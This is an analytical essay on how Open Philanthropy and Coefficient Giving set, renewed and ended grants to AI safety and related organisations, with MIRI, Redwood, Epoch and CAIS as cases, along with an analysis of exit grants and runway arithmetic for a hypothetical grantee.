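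Soares accepted some of the reviewers' other criticisms. He agreed with one reviewer that the lack of natural examples in which the method did better than earlier ones was a weakness. He responded to the objection that the algorithms would take far too long to run by saying that MIRI was looking for a theory of ideal reasoning, not practical software. This answered the objection about running time, but not the advisers' main doubt about whether such a theory would make real AI systems safer.

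#### Why staff still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but staff decided against it because they had doubts about the research. They thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the best way to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't endorse it enough to meet all its needs.

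Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with the five results. MIRI had helped to define the problem of giving an AI the right values when few others worked on it. It had also inspired other researchers and helped start two other grantees. Staff felt MIRI shared their values, and they wanted to compensate it for the time its leaders had spent on the review. They also admitted that their judgement of the research might be wrong.

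Staff also had reservations about MIRI's limited contact with universities and limited experience with machine learning. They believed its undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety.

Staff expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To renew again at that point, they would probably need a stronger and more easily judged case that the research mattered, impressive results from MIRI's new work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. They thought further renewals after two or three years were unlikely without a stronger case for the research.

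### The 2017 renewal

The next grant was for $3.75 million over three years, or 2.5 times as much per year. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than planned.

One was a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had by then written up. The anonymous reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Staff had previously found no one as qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's work.

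The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more AI grants by 2017, so staff worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. This could justify a larger grant even if MIRI's work had not improved.

The grant aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. MIRI also quoted a March 2017 post in which Open Philanthropy said it typically avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding. That position was firmer than the "nervousness" Karnofsky described in 2021.

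#### Whether one review justified the increase

Staff had some good reasons to change their minds. In 2016 they had said they would remain uncertain about logical induction until they could read it, and the review was about that result. They had also struggled to tell whether earlier reviewers disliked the work or lacked the background to appreciate it. Enthusiasm from a highly qualified reader made it more plausible that those reviewers had lacked the background.

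Staff were still sceptical, given the balance of their advisers' opinions, but they now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder that accepts many failures in return for a few large successes can reasonably act on such a chance. For example, if staff had raised their estimate of that chance from 2% to 5%, the expected value of the grant would have more than doubled, though they would still have expected it to fail.

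How much one review should change staff's estimate of the research depends on how many other people they asked. Suppose staff start with a 5% chance that the research is extremely valuable. A reader of this quality has a 60% chance of being very positive if the research is that valuable and a 10% chance if it isn't. One very positive review raises the estimate to 24%. But if staff ask five such people independently and only one is very positive, the estimate falls to about 1%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many qualified people had read the finished paper. Most of the less enthusiastic reviews from 2016 were of other work, so they shouldn't count fully against the paper.

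The review also appears to have addressed only part of the original objection. Staff presented it mainly as evidence about the technical quality of MIRI's research, but the first of their 2016 conditions was a stronger case that the research was relevant to AI risk, which technical quality alone does not establish.

The review was a good reason to continue funding, and perhaps to increase it somewhat, but a weak basis for more than doubling the yearly amount and committing for three years before the deeper reassessment planned for 2018. A one-year increase would have let staff see whether other strong researchers agreed with the review.

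During 2017, MIRI also began new research that it mostly kept private, so the published result that had impressed the reviewer was a poor guide to the work that the next three years of general support would fund.

### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

For its next two grants to MIRI, Open Philanthropy no longer had one officer recommend the amount. In 2019 it gave the task to a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers, who set grants for several of the largest organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains the procedure:

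1. Members read material from the organisations and discussed them, including how much more money each could use.
2. Each member voted on how to divide a set budget among the organisations. A member could also vote to save some of it for later.
3. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the final grants.

Suppose five members have $20 million to divide, and their votes for MIRI are $2 million, $2 million, $3 million, $3 million and $10 million. MIRI gets the average, $4 million, although four of the five wanted to give it less. If the last member had also voted for $3 million, MIRI would get $2.6 million. Staff chose averaging over a majority vote or consensus so that individual judgement could still count, which suited MIRI because opinion about it was so divided.

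The committee's budget affects the size of every grant. If the members had $30 million and voted for the same proportions, MIRI would get $6 million even if their opinion of its work hadn't improved. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the committee's actual budget or the individual votes.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because its staff found it hard to judge the right size of grant and didn't think they were providing enough oversight, given how much of the organisations' funding they supplied. Staff also thought some individual donors overestimated how deeply Open Philanthropy investigated grants. For example, a donor might have wrongly assumed that MIRI's next two grants followed another review like the one in 2016.

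#### The 2019 and 2020 grants

MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from the committee's first round. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the total as $2,652,500, because staff added $540,000 that November. The grant supplemented the 2017 award, which still had a payment to come. As first announced, it raised MIRI's annual funding from Open Philanthropy from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.3 million in 2019. The 2018 figure includes a separate $150,000 grant to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety.

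The 2020 grant was much larger, at $7,703,750 over two years. Together with about $1.06 million still due from 2019, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. That was nearly three times the yearly amount staff had refused in 2016.

For both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that it had set the amount according to the committee's combined judgement. It gave no new argument for MIRI's research. Staff may have believed that MIRI had met the 2016 conditions for further support, but they did not say so on either grant page.

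Most of the increase in yearly support since 2018 matches the growth in MIRI's budget. Half of MIRI's conservative budget estimate in 2017 was $1.25 million, which implies a budget of $2.5 million a year. By 2020, yearly support of $4.38 million was about 60% of the budget, which implies a budget of $7.3 million. If the share had stayed at half, yearly support would have risen to about $3.65 million. The larger budget accounts for about three quarters of the increase, and the larger share accounts for the rest. These causes overlap, since MIRI could plan a larger budget partly because it expected generous funders.

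MIRI's recent results gave the committee little reason for such an increase. In December 2019, two months before the award, MIRI said it was making "steady progress" on its main research but was disappointed with the concrete results so far. The committee may have learned more from MIRI's private material, or may have thought it was too early to judge the work.

Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the other $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership, but other funders paid Delo's part, so MIRI received the full amount.

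### How MIRI's funding ended

Ten months after the 2020 award, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, no longer had enough hope in the research to make it their main work. Soares wasn't sure whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research or moved to new experiments.

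Open Philanthropy knew in 2020 that it was funding a long shot, so the failure doesn't show that the grant was a mistake. General support also let MIRI stop the research as soon as its leaders lost confidence in it. But the failure gave staff an obvious reason to look hard at any request for more money.

MIRI soon had less need to ask Open Philanthropy for money. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported two gifts of cryptocurrency in May 2021. An anonymous investor gave $15.6 million, and Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. Together the gifts exceeded the general support Open Philanthropy had given MIRI since 2016, which totaled about $14.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025, so it worked much like a multi-year grant.

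The 2020 grant covered 2020 and 2021. The committee closed in February 2022, and two of Open Philanthropy's own teams took over its work. Open Philanthropy seems to have made no further grant to MIRI, and neither organisation mentions a refusal or an exit grant in its public account.

In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI said it hadn't needed to raise money for some time because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans. It still had about $16 million, enough for two years. Open Philanthropy's support therefore most likely lapsed when the last grant ran out. Critics of Open Philanthropy have written that MIRI could no longer get money from it, which may also be true, but MIRI doesn't mention an application in its account.

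By then a renewal would have paid for very different work. MIRI had started scaling back its technical research in late 2020, and in 2023 it began to move into communications and policy. It now wanted an international effort by governments to suspend the most advanced AI research. MIRI didn't know how many of its earlier research funders would support this.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million donation from Dustin Moskovitz, received early in 2026 after MIRI had raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. The donation was larger than any grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy. It shows that Moskovitz was willing to support MIRI years after the last known grant from the organisation he mainly funds. It isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff had changed their view, because MIRI describes it as a donation from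 Moskovitz and doesn't mention Coefficient Giving.

### Redwood and Epoch

Redwood received far more money at the start than MIRI did, with far less public explanation. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made it four general-support grants totalling $9.42 million. Redwood was then a new organisation with little published work to assess. Beckstead, who had led the review of MIRI, was the grant investigator. The public page described Redwood's purpose in one sentence and did not assess its staff or plans.

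Redwood's next grant, in August 2022, was for $10.7 million over 18 months. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave another $5.3 million, with no stated term. Yearly support fell by about a quarter if that money was for one year, and by about half if it was for 18 months. The grant page gives no reason for the decrease, which could have been due to a lower opinion of Redwood's work, a smaller budget at Redwood or more money from other donors.

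Redwood's 2026 grant of more than $70 million over two years pays about five times as much per year as its 2022 grant. Coefficient Giving credited Redwood with a record of pioneering important areas of research. It also mentioned that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had helped with an independent investigation of a serious security incident involving AI agents. Both reasons are based on past work, but Coefficient Giving published no outside assessment with them.

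Coefficient Giving also said Redwood was one of the grantees its staff had encouraged to propose something bigger. Staff had been asking strong grantees how they might use larger budgets for computing and for salaries that could compete for top researchers.

Epoch's three-year, $68 million renewal was more than double its support over the previous four years. The earlier support must have averaged less than $8.5 million a year, and the new grant averages $22.7 million, at least 2.7 times as much. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity in order to expand its data and its tests of AI models and to add work on the economics of AI, so its annual funding is growing about as fast as the organisation.

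Coefficient Giving described Epoch as a "public source of truth" on AI progress. Epoch's work is probably easier to judge than MIRI's was. If Epoch estimates how many AI chips companies have bought, other analysts can compare the estimate with sales figures, and a funder can see who uses it. In 2016, few people could tell whether a MIRI theorem about logical uncertainty would ever matter for safety, and by 2020 much of MIRI's research was private.

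### Output, trust and the funder's budget

Past output seems to have mattered most in the two 2026 renewals, since Coefficient Giving gave it as the main reason for choosing these groups. But a funder's short post about its successful grantees is weak evidence. Coefficient Giving would probably describe any group's record favourably when announcing a $70 million grant to it, and the post doesn't compare these groups with others whose renewals were smaller.

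Open Philanthropy didn't always need a favourable assessment of a grantee's output to increase its support. Staff had assessed MIRI's research more thoroughly than that of most grantees and thought little of it, yet MIRI's yearly support rose almost ninefold in four years. One good review contributed to the increase in 2017, but the later, larger increase came without any published reason to think better of the research.

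Trust in MIRI's people probably explains some of this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy staff thought that MIRI had done good in ways they couldn't have predicted and might do so again, which was partly a judgement about the people who worked there. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that his views had changed "fairly dramatically" on the potential of many people and ideas in effective altruism. He had also changed his mind about how much metrics and quick feedback should count in choosing what to fund.

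Trust is an even more likely explanation for Redwood's first grants, because Open Philanthropy's staff had so little of Redwood's output to judge. They may also have been persuaded by its plans, or have had more to spend than in 2016. Giving grants on trust can let good researchers start before they have anything to show, but it can also favour people the funder already knows. When staff publish no reasons for a grant, an outsider can't tell which of these happened.

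The funder's budget affects how large a successful renewal can be. Coefficient Giving expected its AI commitments in 2026 to be about six times those of 2024. If Larkfield received $1 million in 2024, it would need about $6 million in 2026 to keep the same share of the programme. Redwood's and Epoch's yearly support grew less than sixfold, though measured from earlier years.

A group like Epoch may also get a larger renewal partly because its funder expects to have more to give in two years. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving was expected to be one of two main channels for new giving by people with shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.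 Coefficient Giving says it is helping organisations grow now so that they can use such money well later.

Even while its spending was growing so quickly, Coefficient Giving expected to keep refusing many good proposals and didn't think every organisation should expand, so a larger budget can't explain why staff chose Redwood and Epoch over others. But a grantee whose renewal triples in a year like 2026 shouldn't assume that the staff's opinion of its work has risen nearly as much. If the programme later shrinks, the grantee's funding could fall even though its work is as good as before.

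## Ending support for one grantee: exit grants

The funder's only published rule about exit grants seems to be in its farm animal programme's guide for grantees. When staff choose not to renew a renewable grant, Coefficient Giving often provides one more year of funding "at the same annual level" to help with the transition. The programme doesn't guarantee this, and staff decide case by case.

If Larkfield had received $2 million over two years, an exit grant under this rule would be $1 million for a third year. The AI programme has also made exit grants, but it isn't required to follow the rule.

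### Endings without an exit grant

Many grants end without anyone deciding against a renewal. One-off project grants usually finish on schedule, as do experimental grants such as the $200,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Humane Society International over two years for work with egg producers in Mexico.

A renewable grant can also run out because the grantee doesn't ask for another, as probably happened with MIRI. To outsiders, this looks the same as Open Philanthropy declining to renew without making an exit grant.

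An exit grant's title may not identify it as one. The last general-support grant to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, is titled "General Support (2020)" and is labeled an exit grant only in the text underneath, so searching titles for the phrase won't find it. Coefficient Giving no longer writes a summary for each grant, so readers may be unable to identify a recent exit grant unless staff put the label in the title.

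### Exit grants since 2016

The term "exit grant" was in use by November 2016, when Good Ventures, with input from GiveWell, gave $368,587 to New Incentives, a charity that paid women in West Africa to give birth at health facilities. Open Philanthropy recorded $205,024 of this as an "exit grant" for closing that programme. The other $163,563 was for a pilot that paid families to have their children immunised.

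New Incentives therefore left a programme but kept its funder. Good Ventures later gave it another $820,000 for the immunisation work. In January 2021 it received $16.8 million, which Open Philanthropy's *New Incentives — General Support (2021)* lists under charities that GiveWell recommends. Lightcone's 2023 exit grant was similar, since it covered Lightcone's other projects while support for LessWrong continued.

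The table includes every exit grant found in the two organisations' public pages, and is probably incomplete.

| Grantee | Awarded | Exit grant | Stated length | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives | November 2016 | $205,024 | – | closing a programme |
| Future of Research | July 2017 | $150,000 | – | funder's priorities changed |
| Charity Science Health | December 2019 | $214,425 | to May 2020 | GiveWell had ended support |
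| CFAR | February 2020 | $375,000 | about 1 year | – |
| Center for AI Safety | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | about 1 year | – |
| Lightcone (other projects) | 2023 | $370,000 | – | – |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | – | – |
| FABRIC | 2024 | $582,000 | about 1 year | – |
| Non-Trivial | April 2025 | $916,374 | 2 years | – |
| Greenfield Project | – | $250,000 | about 1 year | – |
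| Precision Development | – | $100,000 | – | GiveWell dropped a category |
| Crate Free USA | – | $69,900 | 2 years | – |
| Animal Nepal | – | $55,000 | – | – |

A year is the most common length for an exit grant, but some are shorter or longer. Open Philanthropy's *Charity Science Health — Exit Grant* covered only about six months of costs. But GiveWell had decided in May 2019 to stop supporting the charity, so the charity had a year between that decision and the end of the funding. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* records two years of support for an online fellowship for young people.

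### Testing the "same annual level" rule

Three of the earlier grants have a stated term, so their yearly level is easy to calculate.

Open Philanthropy gave $300,000 over two years to Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works, and then gave it an exit grant of $150,000. If the exit grant covered one year, it matched the annual amount of the earlier funding.

CFAR's exit grant provided less per year than its 2018 renewal. The renewal was for $1 million over two years, or $500,000 a year, and the exit grant provided $375,000 for about a year, or about 75% of the earlier annual amount.

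In February 2024, FABRIC, a Czech organisation that runs rationality camps for talented young people, received a two-year grant of $1,436,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC general support*. That averages $718,000 a year, and the $582,000 exit grant was 81% of that yearly amount. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC rationality camp programs* records another two-year grant of $500,000. If the two grants ran at the same time, FABRIC had been receiving $968,000 a year, and the exit grant was only 60% of that.

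FABRIC may still have had plenty of time. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC general support 2024* dates the exit grant to the same year as the two-year award it followed. FABRIC therefore had at least 14 months of the older grant left, and if it used the exit money afterwards, its funding would last until about February 2027. An early exit grant, even one below the previous funding level, can be more useful than a full year's funding that arrives just as the old grant ends.

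#### The Center for AI Safety

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in November 2022. CAIS received another $4,025,729 in general support in April 2023 and an exit grant of $1,866,559 six months later. The exit grant was 20% of the two earlier general-support grants combined. A separate $1,433,000 paid for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes.

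A fall from $9.2 million to $1.9 million looks severe, but neither of the earlier grants has a stated term. The comparison depends on how long staff meant them to last:

| Assumption | Earlier yearly level | Exit grant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Both grants covered the 11 months before the exit | $10.0 million | 19% |
| Both grants together covered two years | $4.6 million | 41% |
| The April grant alone covered one year | $4.0 million | 46% |
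| The April grant alone covered 26 months | $1.9 million | 100% |

The last assumption is doubtful because it leaves out the larger grant from November. A considerable cut is more likely. But if CAIS still had unspent money from the earlier grants, its spending may not have fallen as much as its new income.

#### The Foundation for American Innovation

In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, $552,500 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* lists a final grant of $423,500 in July 2024. The exit grant was 77% as large as the first, but Open Philanthropy stated no term for either.

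If the first grant covered the 13 months between the awards, FAI had been receiving $510,000 a year, and a one-year exit grant was 83% of that. If the first grant covered two years, the exit grant was about 50% more than FAI had been receiving each year. Both grants funded FAI's AI safety work, so the exit threatened that programme rather than the whole think tank.

#### Non-Trivial

Non-Trivial's exit grant averages $458,000 a year. Its previous award, in October 2023, was about $1,265,000 with no stated term. If that money lasted the 18 months until the exit grant, the yearly amount fell by nearly half. Staff may have preferred a longer, smaller grant so the fellowship could shrink gradually.

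This evidence doesn't establish how the AI programme handles exit grants. The grants to CFAR and FABRIC, the two cases closest to AI with known terms, fell short of the farm animal programme's standard, but neither came from the AI programme. The farm animal programme has also departed from its usual pattern, giving Crate Free USA a two-year exit grant.

### What became of the grantees

CAIS continued operating after its exit year. In January 2025, it and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions for AI models.

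FAI also continued. It already had at least one other donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it $189,000 in general support in July 2023, a year before the exit.

FABRIC found some replacement money in the same fund's 2025 round. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC* lists $85,000 from Jaan Tallinn, of which $75,000 was a matching pledge. The full $85,000 is about 15% of FABRIC's exit grant, so FABRIC would need several more donors to continue at the same size.

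A grantee that loses general support can still receive a project grant later. In August 2022, two and a half years after its exit grant to CFAR, Open Philanthropy gave the organisation $700,000 over two years for a summer programme for high school students, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*. Open Philanthropy had also supported the programme in 2018.

Non-Trivial's two years run until about April 2027, so it is too early to know whether the fellowship will survive without Open Philanthropy's money.

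### How much time an exit grant buys

A grantee can estimate how long it will last with a short calculation:

**Months = (free reserves + exit grant − closing costs) ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income from other sources)**

Free reserves exclude money that donors have restricted to particular projects. Closing costs are the money the organisation would need to shut down properly, including for paying final salaries, ending a lease and preparing final accounts.

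Suppose Larkfield spends $2 million a year, or about $167,000 a month, and other donors provide half of that. Once Coefficient Giving's regular support ends, Larkfield is short about $83,000 a month. It has $300,000 in free reserves and would need $200,000 to close. If it receives a $1 million exit grant and sets aside the closing costs, it has $1.1 million left, enough to cover the shortfall for 13.2 months.

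The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Months |
|---|---|
| No exit grant | 1.2 |
| $750,000 exit grant | 10.2 |
| $1 million exit grant | 13.2 |
| $1 million, and other donors halve their giving | 8.8 |
| $1 million, and Larkfield cuts spending by 10% at once | 16.5 |
| $1 million, and a new donor gives $25,000 a month from month 7 | 16.3 |

An immediate 10% cut helps Larkfield slightly more than a new donor who gives $300,000 a year but takes six months to start. Larkfield is in the most danger if other donors follow the main funder and stop giving. Its money then runs out in less than nine months, even though its exit grant is as large as its old yearly grant.

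The calculation should use planned spending, not last year's. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, and at that rate its $16 million in reserves would have lasted almost three years. But MIRI was hiring, and it counted on the reserves lasting only two years.

#### Where replacement money might come from

A safety group that loses its main funder in 2026 has more places to apply than CAIS had in 2023. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser described dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. But he thought most of this money was held up because very few advisers could find and check suitable projects. Larkfield could therefore run out of money before getting a large grant, even if it had a good chance of getting one eventually.

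Funders that move quickly tend to make smaller grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Manifund, an online platform that can make grants in days, and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants range from $5,000 to $200,000. Even $200,000 would cover Larkfield's shortfall for only 2.4 months.

### What the grantee has to do

Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a checklist for grantees who receive an exit grant. The calculation suggests the following order for Larkfield's 13 months:

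1. **In the first weeks**, ask the investigator why support is ending, when the money expires, whether a later project proposal would be welcome, and what staff will tell other funders who ask.
2. **In the first month**, work out the closing date and a smaller budget. Any cut saves more if it starts early.
3. **By month 2**, tell employees and other main donors. Staff need time to plan, and donors may react badly if they learn the news from a grant page.
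4. **By month 9**, submit the last applications that could still save the organisation. If a new funder takes three months to decide and another month to pay, a later application would bring money too late.
5. **At month 10 or 11**, decide whether to continue, merge with another group or close. Larkfield should stop signing contracts that run past its closing date unless it has new money.
6. **If it closes**, hand over its data and software to people who will use them, settle its debts and pass any remaining assets to another charity.

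Steps 2 and 4 conflict, because if Larkfield dismisses its best researchers to save money, it has less to offer a new funder. Cutting a whole project and keeping one strong team may be better than reducing every team by the same amount.

### What the parties have said about reasons

Open Philanthropy published no reason for ending its support of CAIS, FAI, FABRIC or Non-Trivial, and none of the four seems to have given one publicly. Open Philanthropy explained at some length why it liked CFAR's workshops, which it hoped would lead promising people into more useful careers, but didn't explain why the award was an exit grant.

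Changes in how Open Philanthropy described CAIS's work are a poor guide to why it ended support. It described the work as technical research and field-building in November 2022, and had added advocacy by April 2023. But it gave CAIS another $4 million when it first mentioned advocacy. Staff may have later changed their minds about that work, expected CAIS to find other donors easily, or had a reason outsiders don't know.

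In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work, though it later partly reversed that decision. The decision is plausibly connected to the exits of Non-Trivial and FABRIC, which both work with young people. Non-Trivial's exit came after it, and FABRIC's may have too. But CAIS's exit came the year before the decision.

Open Philanthropy gave reasons for ending support more readily in its early years. When it stopped funding Future of Research, it said it had spent less time on science policy than planned and wasn't "in a position to properly evaluate" the group's work. *Precision Development exit grant* attributes that exit to GiveWell's decision to stop naming "standout charities". Neither reason concerned the quality of the grantee's work, which made both easy to publish.

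### Whether to explain an exit in public

Other donors benefit most from an explanation. If Larkfield's page has only the words "exit grant", a donor can't tell whether staff thought the research was weak or had stopped funding that kind of research, and those reasons should lead to very different decisions. When Open Philanthropy published its long assessment of MIRI in 2016, it expected "substantial interest" in a frank account from donors and potential donors. Such an account is at least as useful to donors when a grantee's largest funder leaves.

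An explanation can also hurt the grantee. Larkfield has about a year to replace half its income, and public criticism from the field's largest funder could discourage the donors it needs. Some employees might leave immediately. The criticism could also be wrong, and a small charity would struggle to answer it. The funder's staff may also know things they can't fairly publish, such as a complaint about a manager.

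Explaining only the harmless exits would not solve the problem. Suppose a funder makes ten exit grants, five because of doubts about the work and five because its own priorities changed. If it explains none of them, a donor who knows this split would give each grantee a 50% chance of having done poor work. If it explains four of the five exits caused by changed priorities, five of the six unexplained exits involve doubts about the work, and the chance for each of those six grantees rises to 83%. The one among them whose work was never in doubt is now much worse off than if the funder had explained none of the exits.

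Giving a short reason for every exit would avoid this, but it would also reveal which five grantees did work that staff doubted. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliable the staff's judgement is and how many other donors would follow it. Many AI safety donors have little time to investigate for themselves, so one sentence of criticism could determine whether a group survives.

A better minimum is to give the grantee the full reasons in a private letter, early in the exit year, with permission to share it. If Larkfield lost its funding because of a change in priorities, it could show donors the letter. If Open Philanthropy's staff doubted its research, Larkfield could answer the criticism in its applications. It might prefer to hide the letter in that case, but donors could ask to see it and draw their own conclusions if Larkfield refused.

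When Open Philanthropy does publish an assessment, the grantee can review it first, as staff at MIRI, CFAR and Future of Research did with the pages about their grants. This lets grantees correct factual errors, but it can also encourage the funder to leave out its most serious doubts.

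## Ending support for a whole kind of work

A grantee can lose its funding even if its work has not gotten worse. Since 2022, this has happened to AI safety groups for three reasons: Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar, Good Ventures stopped paying for certain kinds of work, and a nonprofit called Kairos took over the grants to university groups.

### A higher funding bar

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the groups its founders had funded needed other donors. Open Philanthropy had less to give them, because its spending had been rising and the price of Meta shares had fallen. Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff could still approve urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to pass a higher bar.

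The pause lasted less than two months. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how staff had set the new bar:

1. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged their lists. If staff could make only one of two grants, the one they would choose ranked higher. The list included some grants by FTX's funders.
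2. Staff estimated how much they could spend each year if the money for this work had to last 20 to 50 years.
3. They divided the ranking into tiers, worked out what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier, and chose a cut-off that relied heavily on intuition.

Staff would now fund anything as good as the grants in the top four tiers. They would fund tier 5 grants only under some conditions, for instance if a grant took little time to investigate. By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have met the new bar.

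He stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants, and he expected total spending on this work to stay level or rise. Suppose a programme gave $100 million under the old bar and has another $100 million for the next round. If only $55 million of the old grants would pass the new bar, $45 million of the new money goes to groups that the programme didn't fund before. The groups that lose funding may be doing the same work as when staff first approved them.

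The second step made grantees' funding depend on the stock market. At a real return of 5%, a funder with $1 billion can spend about $80 million a year for 20 years, or $55 million a year for 50 years. If its shares halve in value, the 20-year figure falls to $40 million, so a fall in the market can affect annual spending more than the choice between 20 and 50 years. The AI investments that Chen worries about could cause this problem again.

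For now, the pressure is to expand support rather than end it. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026, and spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

#### What grantees could find out

Asked whether many existing projects would lose their funding, Karnofsky said he expected "more funding discontinuations than usual". He added that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan when it ended support. He did not promise a minimum notice period or an exit grant.

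The percentages are shares of dollars, so we can't tell from them how many grantees were at risk. One reader found 142 relevant grants in the public database, worth about $235 million. The ten largest totaled $129 million, and the other 132 totaled $106 million, or 45%. The money below the new bar could therefore have gone to more than a hundred small grantees or to fewer than ten large ones.

A grantee couldn't easily work out its own position either, because Karnofsky defined the bar by comparison with particular grants that only staff knew. Several grantees, including Lightcone and the research group Rethink Priorities, offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their tiers. Others objected that readers would mistake a quick ranking of grants for a ranking of organisations. One commenter expected that staff had taken more care over grants near the cut-off than over the order of the top tiers,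 so a published tier might be off by one.

Those are good arguments against a public list, but weaker ones against telling each grantee its tier privately. If Larkfield had known its grant was in tier 5, it could have started looking for other donors before its renewal. It would also have learned something about how staff had split its request. Staff sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million, so a higher bar could halve Larkfield's grant without ending it.

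### Good Ventures leaves several areas

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would withdraw from "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. These sub-causes accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected, and it apologised for any harm to them. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

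The percentages measure the effect on the donor. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above 2024, and donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million of the 2024 total. Good Ventures therefore probably gave about $550 million through Open Philanthropy in 2024, and 5% of that is about $28 million. A $1 million grant to Larkfield would be about 0.2% of the donor's giving but half of Larkfield's budget.

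Good Ventures published no list of the areas. Forum participants named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds, which is research on whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Other donors who wanted to step in therefore had to rely on such comments or ask Open Philanthropy.

#### Digital minds

Digital minds research mostly lost prospective funding. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, described it as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund, and he invited other donors to get in touch. A forum participant familiar with Rethink Priorities' finances thought the group had probably lost significant funding for this work. The group had found some replacement funding but no long-term commitments.

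Other donors responded within a year. In *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* (May 2025), Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures announced a joint programme of research fellowships, support for people changing careers and a call for applied projects. Longview ran another call that closed in July 2026.

On the figures in the previous section, Larkfield would last about 13 months with a $1 million exit grant and just over one month without it. If its main donor had left in June 2024, Larkfield would have needed the exit grant to stay open until the new programme was announced, and would then have had to wait for a decision.

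#### Lightcone

Open Philanthropy continued to support LessWrong after its 2023 exit grant for Lightcone's other projects. After the 2024 decision, according to Habryka, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendations to fund Lightcone. It had ruled out almost any work on building the "rationality community", the network of people around LessWrong who try to improve their own reasoning. There is no public record of a second exit grant.

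There is fairly good evidence that the quality of Lightcone's work did not cause this. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people doing promising work on its priorities, LessWrong cost an estimated $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, though he called such calculations rough and doubted that the surveys had captured harms well. He also guessed that the benefit of extra money fell off faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, but thought donors who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options.

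Habryka told donors that his past funders still considered Lightcone highly cost-effective. Rose was more cautious. He said staff never decided whether to renew, or for how much, because Good Ventures made its decision first, and he wrote, "I'm not sure where we would have landed there."

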